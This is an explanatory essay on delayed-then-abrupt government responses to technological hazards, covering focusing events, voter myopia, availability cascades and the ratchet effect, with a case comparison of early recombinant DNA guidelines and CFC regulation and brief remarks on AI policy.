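# Delayed then abrupt government response to emerging technological hazards, and what it suggests for AI

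## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

A technological hazard is a danger that people create through a technique or a product, such as a gas that damages the atmosphere, a reactor that can melt down, or an experiment that might release a new germ. Governments control such hazards mainly through binding measures, meaning laws, regulations and orders backed by penalties. A common complaint is that governments neglect a new danger until something goes wrong and then overcorrect. A columnist in The Hub, a Canadian news and commentary site, compares this to people buying earthquake insurance after an earthquake and letting the policy lapse as the years go by. Scholars of regulation make a milder version of the complaint. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats the lag of law behind technology as a classic pattern, and notes that regulators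 have little information about a technology's benefits and risks while it is emerging.

The popular version of the claim combines three statements: governments act late; they then act abruptly, taking many measures in a short time; and those measures are excessive. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the act with substantial changes in how the United States prevents and handles spills. The response was late and abrupt, but that does not make it excessive. A government could also respond early to a hazard and still do far too much.

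### Warnings, events and windows

A credible warning is the first public statement of a hazard, with evidence, that informed experts took seriously. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published in 2001, covers fourteen hazards. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, it gives 1974, though it notes that some people would say scientists missed important earlier clues.

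A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the government's agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. In the stricter version, as DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues describe it, the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which disasters will hold attention. Many do not, and attention does not guarantee a law. School shootings in the United States, for example, fill the news and the agenda of Congress but do not often change policy.

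The term policy window also comes from Kingdon's theory and means a short period when a major policy change is politically possible. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises the theory as three independent streams (problems, proposed solutions and politics) that flow through the political system at the same time. A window opens when the streams join. A focusing event can help open a window, but so can an election or a change in the public mood.

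A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future catastrophe believable without being that catastrophe. An oil spill can be a focusing event without being a warning shot, if nobody takes it as a sign of something worse to come. People who worry about AI often use the phrase, and they use it loosely. *Warning shot*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes it from "fire alarm", an event that creates common knowledge that a technology threatens human existence, but adds that some writers use both terms for any warning sign. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build AI with general human abilities, uses a narrower meaning, a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment". Many people expect such a disaster to bring governments together, but the paper's model predicts that by itself it would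 not. The definition therefore has to leave out the government response, because otherwise it would be true by definition that warning shots move governments.

### Measuring delay and abruptness

Delay is the time between a credible warning and the first binding government measure against the hazard. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together a collection of fourteen case histories, reports that in many of them the gap lasted years or decades, and in some more than a century. However, it measures the gap up to effective action, which comes later and is less clearly defined than the first binding measure. Britain's Swann Committee, for example, warned in the 1960s that routine antibiotics in livestock would breed resistant bacteria. Officials adopted a diluted version of its advice, and nobody followed up its concerns about resistance until the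 1990s. The delay before the first rule was therefore short, although effective action took decades.

The first binding measure is still the better endpoint for the delay, because two people can look up its date and agree on it, whereas deciding when regulation became "effective" requires judging how much was enough. But this choice makes a government that passed a token rule look more responsive than it was. Where the first measure was weak, it is fairer to give the dates of both the first binding measure and the first effective one.

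The test for abruptness is the share of a government's measures against a hazard that it adopted within two years of a trigger. This share means little unless it is compared with the share that evenly spaced measures would give. If a government adopts twelve measures over twenty years, and nine of them fall in the two years after an accident, the share is 75 percent, compared with 10 percent under even spacing. If the record covered only four years, even spacing would give 50 percent.

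The choice of trigger and the way measures are counted can both distort the figure. An analyst who finds the busiest years and then names whatever happened just before them as the trigger will nearly always find an abrupt response, so the trigger must be fixed first, on grounds unrelated to the measures. A simple count also gives a press notice with legal force the same weight as a landmark statute. DeLeo and colleagues caution that much legislation after disasters only sends more money to existing programmes without changing policy, so a burst of laws in a table of dates may look like an abrupt change in policy when it isn't one.

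### Judging excess

Excess is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because people mean different things by it. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, where both the costs and the benefits may be objective or perceived. It therefore treats overreaction as both a fact and a matter of interpretation. Three tests are available, and they can give different results for the same measure.

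The cost test compares what a measure costs with what it could be expected to prevent, given the evidence available when the government adopted it. A measure that fails this test is an overcorrection in the strict sense. To compare deaths with dollars, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives this as the current figure, for a base year of 2025.

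If each death prevented is valued at $14.2 million, a safety rule that costs $1 billion a year must prevent about 70 deaths a year to break even on lives alone. At the department's 2012 value of $9.1 million, a rule with the same cost would have had to prevent about 110. A historical case should therefore be assessed with the value for the year in which the government acted.

For a rare disaster the same arithmetic gives a probability. Let C be the yearly cost of the measure, V the value of a statistical life, D the number of deaths in the disaster, and e the fraction by which the measure cuts the chance of it. The measure breaks even when the yearly chance of the disaster without it is

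p = C / (V × D × e)

A $1 billion measure that halves the chance of a disaster killing 1,000 people breaks even if the disaster would otherwise have a 14 percent chance of happening each year, or about once in seven years. If the disaster would kill 100,000, the measure breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.14 percent, or about once in 700 years. People can learn from experience whether a disaster happens about every seven years, but they can hardly learn that way whether an unprecedented one would happen every 700. People who agree about a measure's cost and effect can therefore still disagree completely about whether it was excessive.

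The European Environment Agency editors distinguish risk, where analysts can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. They also hold that no credible method reduces the pros and cons of a policy to a single figure. This is a strong objection to a confident verdict that a measure "cost more than it saved", but a weaker one to a break-even figure, which leaves the probability open and only shows how high it would have to be for the measure's benefits to match its costs.

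A calculation that counts only lives also leaves out injuries, damage, lost time and anything hard to price. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses a US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation projected costs of $546 million to $620 million and quantifiable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. It adopted the rule anyway, citing values it could not quantify, since many of the victims are very young children and in some cases the driver is the child's own parent. The shortfall in quantified benefits does not by itself settle whether the department was right.

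The second test is whether the government passed over a cheaper measure that would have done nearly as well. Suppose the $1 billion rule prevents 100 deaths a year, which easily passes the cost test, but a $100 million rule would have prevented 90. The extra $900 million prevents only ten more deaths, at $90 million each, more than six times the official value. A measure can therefore be worth its cost and still be excessive compared with an alternative. The alternative must be one that officials knew about or could have found at the time, and records of what they considered are often sparse.

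The last test, whether the government later dropped the measure as unneeded, is the easiest to apply and the least reliable. Governments drop measures because the danger has passed, an industry lobbied well, or a new party came to power, and they keep useless ones because nobody reviews them. The test therefore depends on why the government dropped the measure. Hansen and Tickner use a related but stricter test in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the European collection. They call a case a regulatory false positive only if regulators acted against a suspected risk and later science showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. Of 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, they found four that qualified: the 1976 swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About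 a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled.

Louis Anthony Cox (2007) responded to an earlier publication of the same study in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argued that its criteria were too generous to regulators because they could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance when scientists knew of no safe threshold of exposure or had found an ambiguous statistical association. The study's count of four false positives out of 88 is therefore best read as a minimum. Even if Cox were wrong about every case, the study assesses only whether the danger existed, and a government can spend far too much on a real danger.

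The tests may give different answers for swine flu. In 1976 US officials feared a pandemic and vaccinated tens of millions of people. The pandemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner record that the response led to some unintended deaths. Judged by later evidence, the programme was unnecessary. The cost test depends instead on the chance of a pandemic that officials could reasonably have assumed in 1976. That chance did not need to be high to justify the programme, because the disease might have killed a great many people.

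### How the record misleads

People remember disasters and forget the hazards that governments dealt with quietly, so a list of famous cases will contain too many late responses. The best-known collections are also biased. In every case in the 2001 European volume, warnings existed but preventive action did not follow. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that they thought suitable. The long delays in that volume are well documented, but they cannot show how often governments are late. The 88 cases have the opposite bias, since they began as a list of complaints about too much regulation. A fair count would start from credible warnings, including forgotten ones, and record how the government responded to each.

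Such a count would have to include warnings that were wrong, which are easy to overlook in hindsight. Once a danger has proved real, people remember the early paper that described it and forget the doubts and rival alarms of the time. In 1998 a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. It offered published evidence, as good warnings do, but there was no such link, and governments that kept vaccinating were right. Some apparent neglect in other cases was the same caution applied to a warning that turned out to be true. Identifying those cases requires looking at what experts said before the outcome was known.

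A successful response is also misleading. If a government bans a chemical in time and nobody falls ill, the visible result is a costly ban and no victims, just as it would be after a false alarm. Later evidence about the hazard itself can sometimes distinguish the two, which is the merit of Hansen and Tickner's approach, despite the disputes over their categories.

The four most cited cases are hard to test in different ways. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, was a laboratory technique whose dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who raised the alarm were among those using it. CFCs were an industrial pollutant that did slow, unseen damage, so the date of the warning is easier to find than a moment of disaster. The attacks of September 11, 2001 used ordinary airliners as weapons, which makes them a poor example of a new technology. The deaths prevented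 by a security measure are also unusually hard to estimate, because attackers can change their methods in response. COVID-19 followed years of general warnings about pandemics and then specific reports from one city, so the delay is either years or weeks, depending on which warnings it is measured from. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, since experts had expected something like it and it spread across the whole world for months.

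## Why do governments wait, and why do they then act all at once?

Governments can wait too long because voters give them little reason to act early, because a hazard is hard to picture or measure, or because the industry behind it persuades them to hold off. Researchers have most closely studied the role of voters, mainly through natural disasters in the United States, where records of damage, spending and votes go back decades.

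### Why governments wait

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched election returns with federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,100 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays out after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood-control works, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Their regressions used county and year fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings in each election, to test whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when spending there was higher than usual.

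An increase in disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party in a county, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. This was true even of projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the reason cannot simply be that a later president gets the credit. Among types of relief, only direct payments to individuals won votes, while shared benefits such as clearing debris did not. Voters may therefore be rewarding money they receive themselves, which preparedness spending rarely provides.

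Healy and Malhotra used the same data to estimate the value of preparedness spending. A 1 percent increase in this spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the increase prevented about $49.4 million in damage. One percent of preparedness spending over two cycles came to $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage. Flood defences keep working after that cycle, although they wear out. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent depreciation a year, they put the total value of a dollar of preparedness spending at about $15.

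The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle figure. It is also an average, and the next project would probably return less than those the government had already chosen. Even so, the bottom of the range is more than the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

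These results do not prove that voters dislike prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would put relief first. Most still preferred prevention after reading arguments for relief, and so did most of those who distrusted government. Survey respondents give up nothing by favoring prevention, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university summary of a different study, also attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its benefits. Officials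 may also misjudge voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. All these findings are compatible if voters want prevention but cannot see who provides it, in which case an official would still gain little by providing it.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers a less obvious explanation. In its mathematical model, voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. The voters don't know politicians' motives. Suppose that some politicians want to protect the public and others want to steer contracts to their friends. Prevention suits the corrupt ones because, if no flood comes, it is hard to tell whether the money bought a sound levee or padded a contract. Voters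 therefore treat heavy spending on prevention as a sign of corruption and punish it, so honest politicians hold back as well. The survey by Gilens and colleagues counts against this explanation. Respondents rated the risk of corruption and waste as only a moderately important reason to prefer relief, and when they judged a hypothetical governor seeking re-election, they rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief.

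People can learn from floods and hurricanes because they recur. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that people are more likely to neglect rare catastrophes. They judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no examples. Their concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, which Wiener calls mass numbing. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the reverse is usually true of familiar dangers. He also argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty is. False alarms can make neglect worse, because they too come easily to mind. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* describes people in New Orleans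 who remembered needless warnings and concluded that they had nothing to fear.

Even a government that wanted to act early would often not know what to do. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, jobs, habits and investments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge concluded that governments should favour decisions they can later reverse. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends rules with periodic review as the default for new technologies. It also warns that companies may respond to a rule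 by getting around it, so regulators cannot learn everything they need by waiting.

Companies can lengthen the delay by demanding proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries did this over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They promoted biased science, cast doubt on the danger in the media and maintained that the evidence did not yet justify action. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor advised Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The tactic works partly because nobody can prove a future harm, and partly because the companies hold much of the evidence. Unless the law requires them to document dangers, they have good reason not to, because opposing lawyers could use the records in court.

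Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that poor evidence may justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because the reports provide the missing evidence.

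There is also a serious case for waiting for evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to establish first how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. A rule based on a guess may miss the real danger and still impose burdens for years. Casper and colleagues fairly object that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose, but this does not answer the argument.

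The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The demand for strong evidence concerns highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. The remaining dispute is mainly about the burden of process rules. Casper and colleagues think it is small, while critics fear that reporting will lead to heavier regulation.

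### Why governments then act suddenly

A visible disaster weakens most of these obstacles at once. The harm now has victims, relief wins votes, and the danger is hard to dismiss as imaginary. The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts care about a problem, even if it is severe. A dramatic event then brings alarm and a confident enthusiasm for solving it quickly. Later the public learns what a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest fades, and another issue replaces it. Politicians who want a law have to pass it during the enthusiasm, before people have absorbed the cost, so measures tend to bunch together.

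Fear also makes people less sensitive to probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein concludes that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Voters may then demand protection from an event whose probability has hardly changed, and the government may spend heavily for little gain.

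The effect has limits, since people do respond to large differences in probability, especially when they notice the costs. One study found that frequent flyers would give up less time and money than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster. The effect can also work in the other direction, and Sunstein notes that people sometimes treat a small but real risk as if it were zero. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* makes a similar point about memorable examples. People tend to act when such an example comes to mind and to do nothing when none does, so the same habits of mind can explain why they first neglect a risk and later become alarmed about it.

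Individual fear becomes political pressure when people influence one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this can happen without a large change in the underlying facts. After a striking event, a few people say that a chemical is dangerous. Others who know little about it reasonably take this as information and repeat it. Some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each new statement makes the danger easier to call to mind and so more believable, which prompts further statements. Activists, companies and officials can start the process deliberately, as when environmental groups publicise toxic waste sites or businesses that want limits on lawsuits publicise enormous damages awards.

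Kuran and Sunstein stress that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that people had long ignored. They also describe cases in which they believe public alarm far exceeded the danger. One is Alar, a chemical that American apple growers used until a national scare in 1989. That judgment is open to dispute, since the US Environmental Protection Agency classed Alar as a probable human carcinogen. An availability cascade explains why alarm spread quickly, but judging whether it was excessive requires evidence about the hazard.

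Fear of blame can lead politicians to do too little before a disaster and too much after it. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Before a disaster, a strict rule brings complaints from the businesses that must pay for it, so an official avoids blame by leaving things alone. Afterwards, the official risks blame for doing too little. If the official tightens the rules and no second disaster follows, nobody can easily show that the rules were unnecessary, but if the official relaxes them and one does follow, the mistake is obvious. Officials therefore have a reason to choose measures that the public can see, even if others would work better.

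The political scientist Moshe Maor defines overreaction as a policy with social costs and no offsetting benefits. He does not consider every overreaction a mistake, since a leader may knowingly choose an excessive measure to calm a frightened public or appear decisive, gambling that it will help politically. Maor also describes "policy bubbles", in which support for an excessive policy reinforces itself for years, much as rising prices attract buyers in a financial bubble. Because his definition leaves room for interpretation, his work is more useful for explaining why a government might overreact than for determining whether it did.

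Alarm and the fear of blame push governments to act but do not determine which action they take. John Kingdon's theory helps explain that choice. It describes problems, solutions and politics as three streams that meet when a policy window opens. Specialists in government, universities and interest groups develop proposals continuously, often with no particular crisis in mind, and discard those that look unworkable or unacceptable. When a window opens, officials have little time to invent anything, so they take up a proposal already in circulation, which its advocates may have devised for a different problem. Kingdon describes how supporters of urban public transport promoted it first as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution and later for energy shortages.

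In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain how policy can change abruptly without a disaster. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policy on most subjects stays nearly still for long periods and occasionally changes a great deal. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials and companies with a stake in them, who share a view of the issue. Change comes when critics present the issue differently and take it to courts, other agencies or other committees. American policy on nuclear power followed this course. Support for the industry was collapsing, and orders for new reactors had stopped, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

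Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the broader pattern in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), using yearly changes in spending by category in several Western democracies. If many small, independent influences determined these changes, they would roughly follow a bell curve. Instead, they found a power law, with many tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would include. For illustration, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, increases above 40 percent are about 700 times rarer than increases above 20 percent. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls with the square of that size, they are only four times rarer. The pattern appeared in both presidential and parliamentary systems, and differences between countries broadly matched how many obstacles their institutions place in the way of a decision.

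The budget figures show that large, sudden changes are a normal feature of government, but not what caused any one of them. Most disasters are also small and a few are enormous, so a government that responded to each in exact proportion could produce a similar pattern.

A sudden response need not be excessive. Suppose a growing hazard justifies one additional rule each year, but inertia keeps the government from acting until it is ten rules behind. It does nothing for nine years and then adopts ten rules in the tenth. A government without inertia would have the same ten rules by then, having adopted one a year. Businesses used to having no rules could easily mistake this catch-up for an overcorrection.

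### Why emergency measures last

Attention fades within months or years, but the measures it produced often remain. Robert Higgs, an economic historian, called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He found that the US government grew sharply during each of the two world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Agency staff and beneficiaries had a stake in keeping the new arrangements, and citizens grew used to them. For example, employers still withhold income tax from Americans' pay, a system Congress adopted in 1943 to help finance the war.

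The ratchet does not apply to private precautions. Sunstein confirms that the share of people with earthquake insurance falls steadily as memories of the last earthquake fade. Households have to keep paying for insurance, so they lose their protection if they forget the risk, whereas a law usually stays in force until somebody repeals it. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) adds that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach, which makes institutions reluctant to reopen it even when new evidence suggests that they should. A sunset clause makes a law more like an insurance policy by ending it on a set date unless legislators renew it.

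A government may keep a crisis measure because it works, so the fact that a measure lasts does not prove it is excessive. Even a measure that the government would never have adopted in quiet times may be the right one. Higgs's account gives a reason to review old measures, but the conclusions should depend on the measures' costs and benefits.

### Where the theories disagree

These theories make different predictions, so a historical case can count against one while supporting another. Combined into a single story, in which inertia gives way to panic and panic leaves bad laws behind, they would fit almost any outcome.

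Punctuated equilibrium predicts that responses will be abrupt, but not that they will be excessive. It fits a government that ignores a hazard for decades and then adopts about the right amount of regulation within a year or two. It fits poorly where a government tightens its rules a little each year as evidence accumulates. It also allows for sudden change without a disaster, so a burst of laws after a court case or a change of committee would support it.

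Availability cascades and probability neglect predict excessive responses to vivid dangers that kill few people and too little action on dull dangers that kill many. If they are right, the strictness of governments' responses should follow publicity more closely than it follows expected deaths. A costly response to a heavily publicised but unlikely threat would be evidence for them, and a measured response to a frightening event would be evidence against them. Blame avoidance predicts more narrowly that officials will prefer precautions the public notices and will be slow to withdraw them.

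Kingdon's theory mainly predicts the content of the response, since the solution most likely to become law is whichever one is ready when the window opens. Whether the response is excessive then depends on the quality of the proposals already in circulation. A legislature could pass a good law in a panic if specialists had a sound draft ready, or a poor one in calm conditions if the only draft available was an old wish list. Researchers can test this prediction because drafts, committee reports and earlier bills are dated. If most of a law's provisions first appeared after the disaster, officials invented the solution under pressure and Kingdon's account fits badly.

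## Why did recombinant DNA get rules in two years and ozone depletion a treaty in thirteen?

Scientists published both warnings in the summer of 1974. On June 28 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. On July 26, in *Science*, eleven American biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued rules for such experiments in June 1976. Governments did not agree to limit CFCs worldwide until September 1987.

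The contrast is smaller than it looks, because it compares a national rule with a treaty. The United States issued its first rule on recombinant DNA in about two years and its first on CFCs in about three, when it required warning labels on spray cans in 1977. The first CFC rule with much effect, a ban on most of those cans, came in 1978, after a little under four years. The ozone treaty also came sooner than any comparable treaty on recombinant DNA. The nearest equivalent, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, mainly covers shipments of modified organisms between countries and leaves laboratory work to each government.

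| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in a leading journal | July 1974 | June 1974 |
| First limits by the US government | June 1976 | March 1978 |
| First binding international controls | January 2000 | September 1987 |
| Direction of later changes | Looser, from December 1978 | Stricter, from June 1990 |

Two things still need explaining: why American action on CFCs went no further than spray cans for almost a decade, and why the recombinant DNA rules then loosened while the CFC rules tightened.

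### Recombinant DNA: rules before any harm

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from more than one source. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular sequences and leave ends that stick to other DNA cut in the same way. With these enzymes, researchers can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. Every descendant of that bacterium carries the foreign gene, so a flask left overnight yields billions of copies. By 1974 researchers had done this with DNA from a frog and a fruit fly.

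*E. coli* was a convenient host for recombinant DNA but a worrying one, because it lives in the human gut and trades genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, phoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Participants at a 1973 conference then asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published the request in *Science* that September. If their short letter counts as the credible warning, the delay was nearly three years rather than two.

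The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids. The letter advised caution, but not a halt, with other animal DNA. It also asked NIH to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The group admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

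Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Berg disliked the word "moratorium", pointing out in the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that the group had thought only certain types of experiment might be dangerous. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method, so some of the people asking for restraint had the most to lose from it.

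About 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with a few lawyers and journalists. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that fear of the hazards had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were more excited by the research. The lawyers' warning that laboratories could be liable for injuries seems to have made the scientists take the risks more seriously. By the last day nearly everyone accepted that research should resume with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The organisers later revised the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), and the National Academy of Sciences approved it on May 20.

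An NIH committee spent the next year turning these principles into guidelines, which NIH released on June 23, 1976. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory that followed good practice, and P2 added limited access and cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets. P3 required inward airflow, and P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks and showers, like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on weakening the host. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, and EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people.

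The barriers could partly substitute for each other. To clone random fragments of human or other primate DNA, for example, a researcher needed either P4 with an EK2 host or P3 with an EK3 host. Nobody had an EK3 host, so in practice the work required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. NIH also prohibited six classes of experiment, including those with the genes for potent toxins and any deliberate release into the environment. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Companies did not depend on grants but followed the guidelines voluntarily.

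Some of the public thought this was too little. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, opened hearings on the day NIH released its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents who were not molecular biologists. The board questioned experts on both sides and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, such as testing host bacteria for unexpected antibiotic resistance. In February 1977, about half a year after the board was appointed, the council made its recommendations the first American law on recombinant DNA.

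Congress meanwhile considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978. Most would have extended the NIH rules to companies, and Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists who had supported the guidelines lobbied hard against making them law, because they feared a law would be slow to change and would let cities add their own rules. Their case grew stronger as evidence came in. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in autumn 1977, and none of the bills passed.

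In 1975, British researchers reported that K-12 usually vanished from volunteers' guts within days. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections, few of whom had been at Asilomar, agreed that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because causing an epidemic takes many traits that the strain lacks. That year Cohen and Annie Chang also showed that living *E. coli* cells could join animal DNA to a plasmid, which suggested that such combinations might arise in nature.

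NIH's own scientists ran the most direct test. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues cloned the entire DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, in weakened *E. coli*. In a P4 laboratory, they gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, and the cloned DNA was far less infectious than the virus. A few of the injection experiments did produce infections, and Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that officials had interpreted the results too favorably.

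NIH loosened the rules in December 1978, a few months before Rowe and Martin published. A researcher could then clone human DNA at P2 with a weakened host. In 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 down to P1, and by the early 1980s it had exempted the great majority of experiments. It rejected a proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary. While the rules were being relaxed, the department that oversees NIH insisted on more public members for the advisory committee.

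### Was it an overcorrection?

James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, soon called the episode a mistake. He had a point, because the rules slowed research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to clone the human insulin gene under P4 conditions, but rat DNA had contaminated their samples. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first that year by building the gene chemically, which the guidelines treated more leniently. Other groups lost months or years.

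By the cost test, though, the first rules look defensible. Suppose the guidelines cost $100 million a year in today's money and would have prevented a laboratory-made epidemic that killed 100,000 people. At the current official value of a life, they would break even if the yearly chance of such an epidemic were about one in 14,000. In 1976 nobody had data that could support or rule out a chance of that size. It was reasonable to accept a moderate cost for a few years while researchers ran the tests that would settle the matter.

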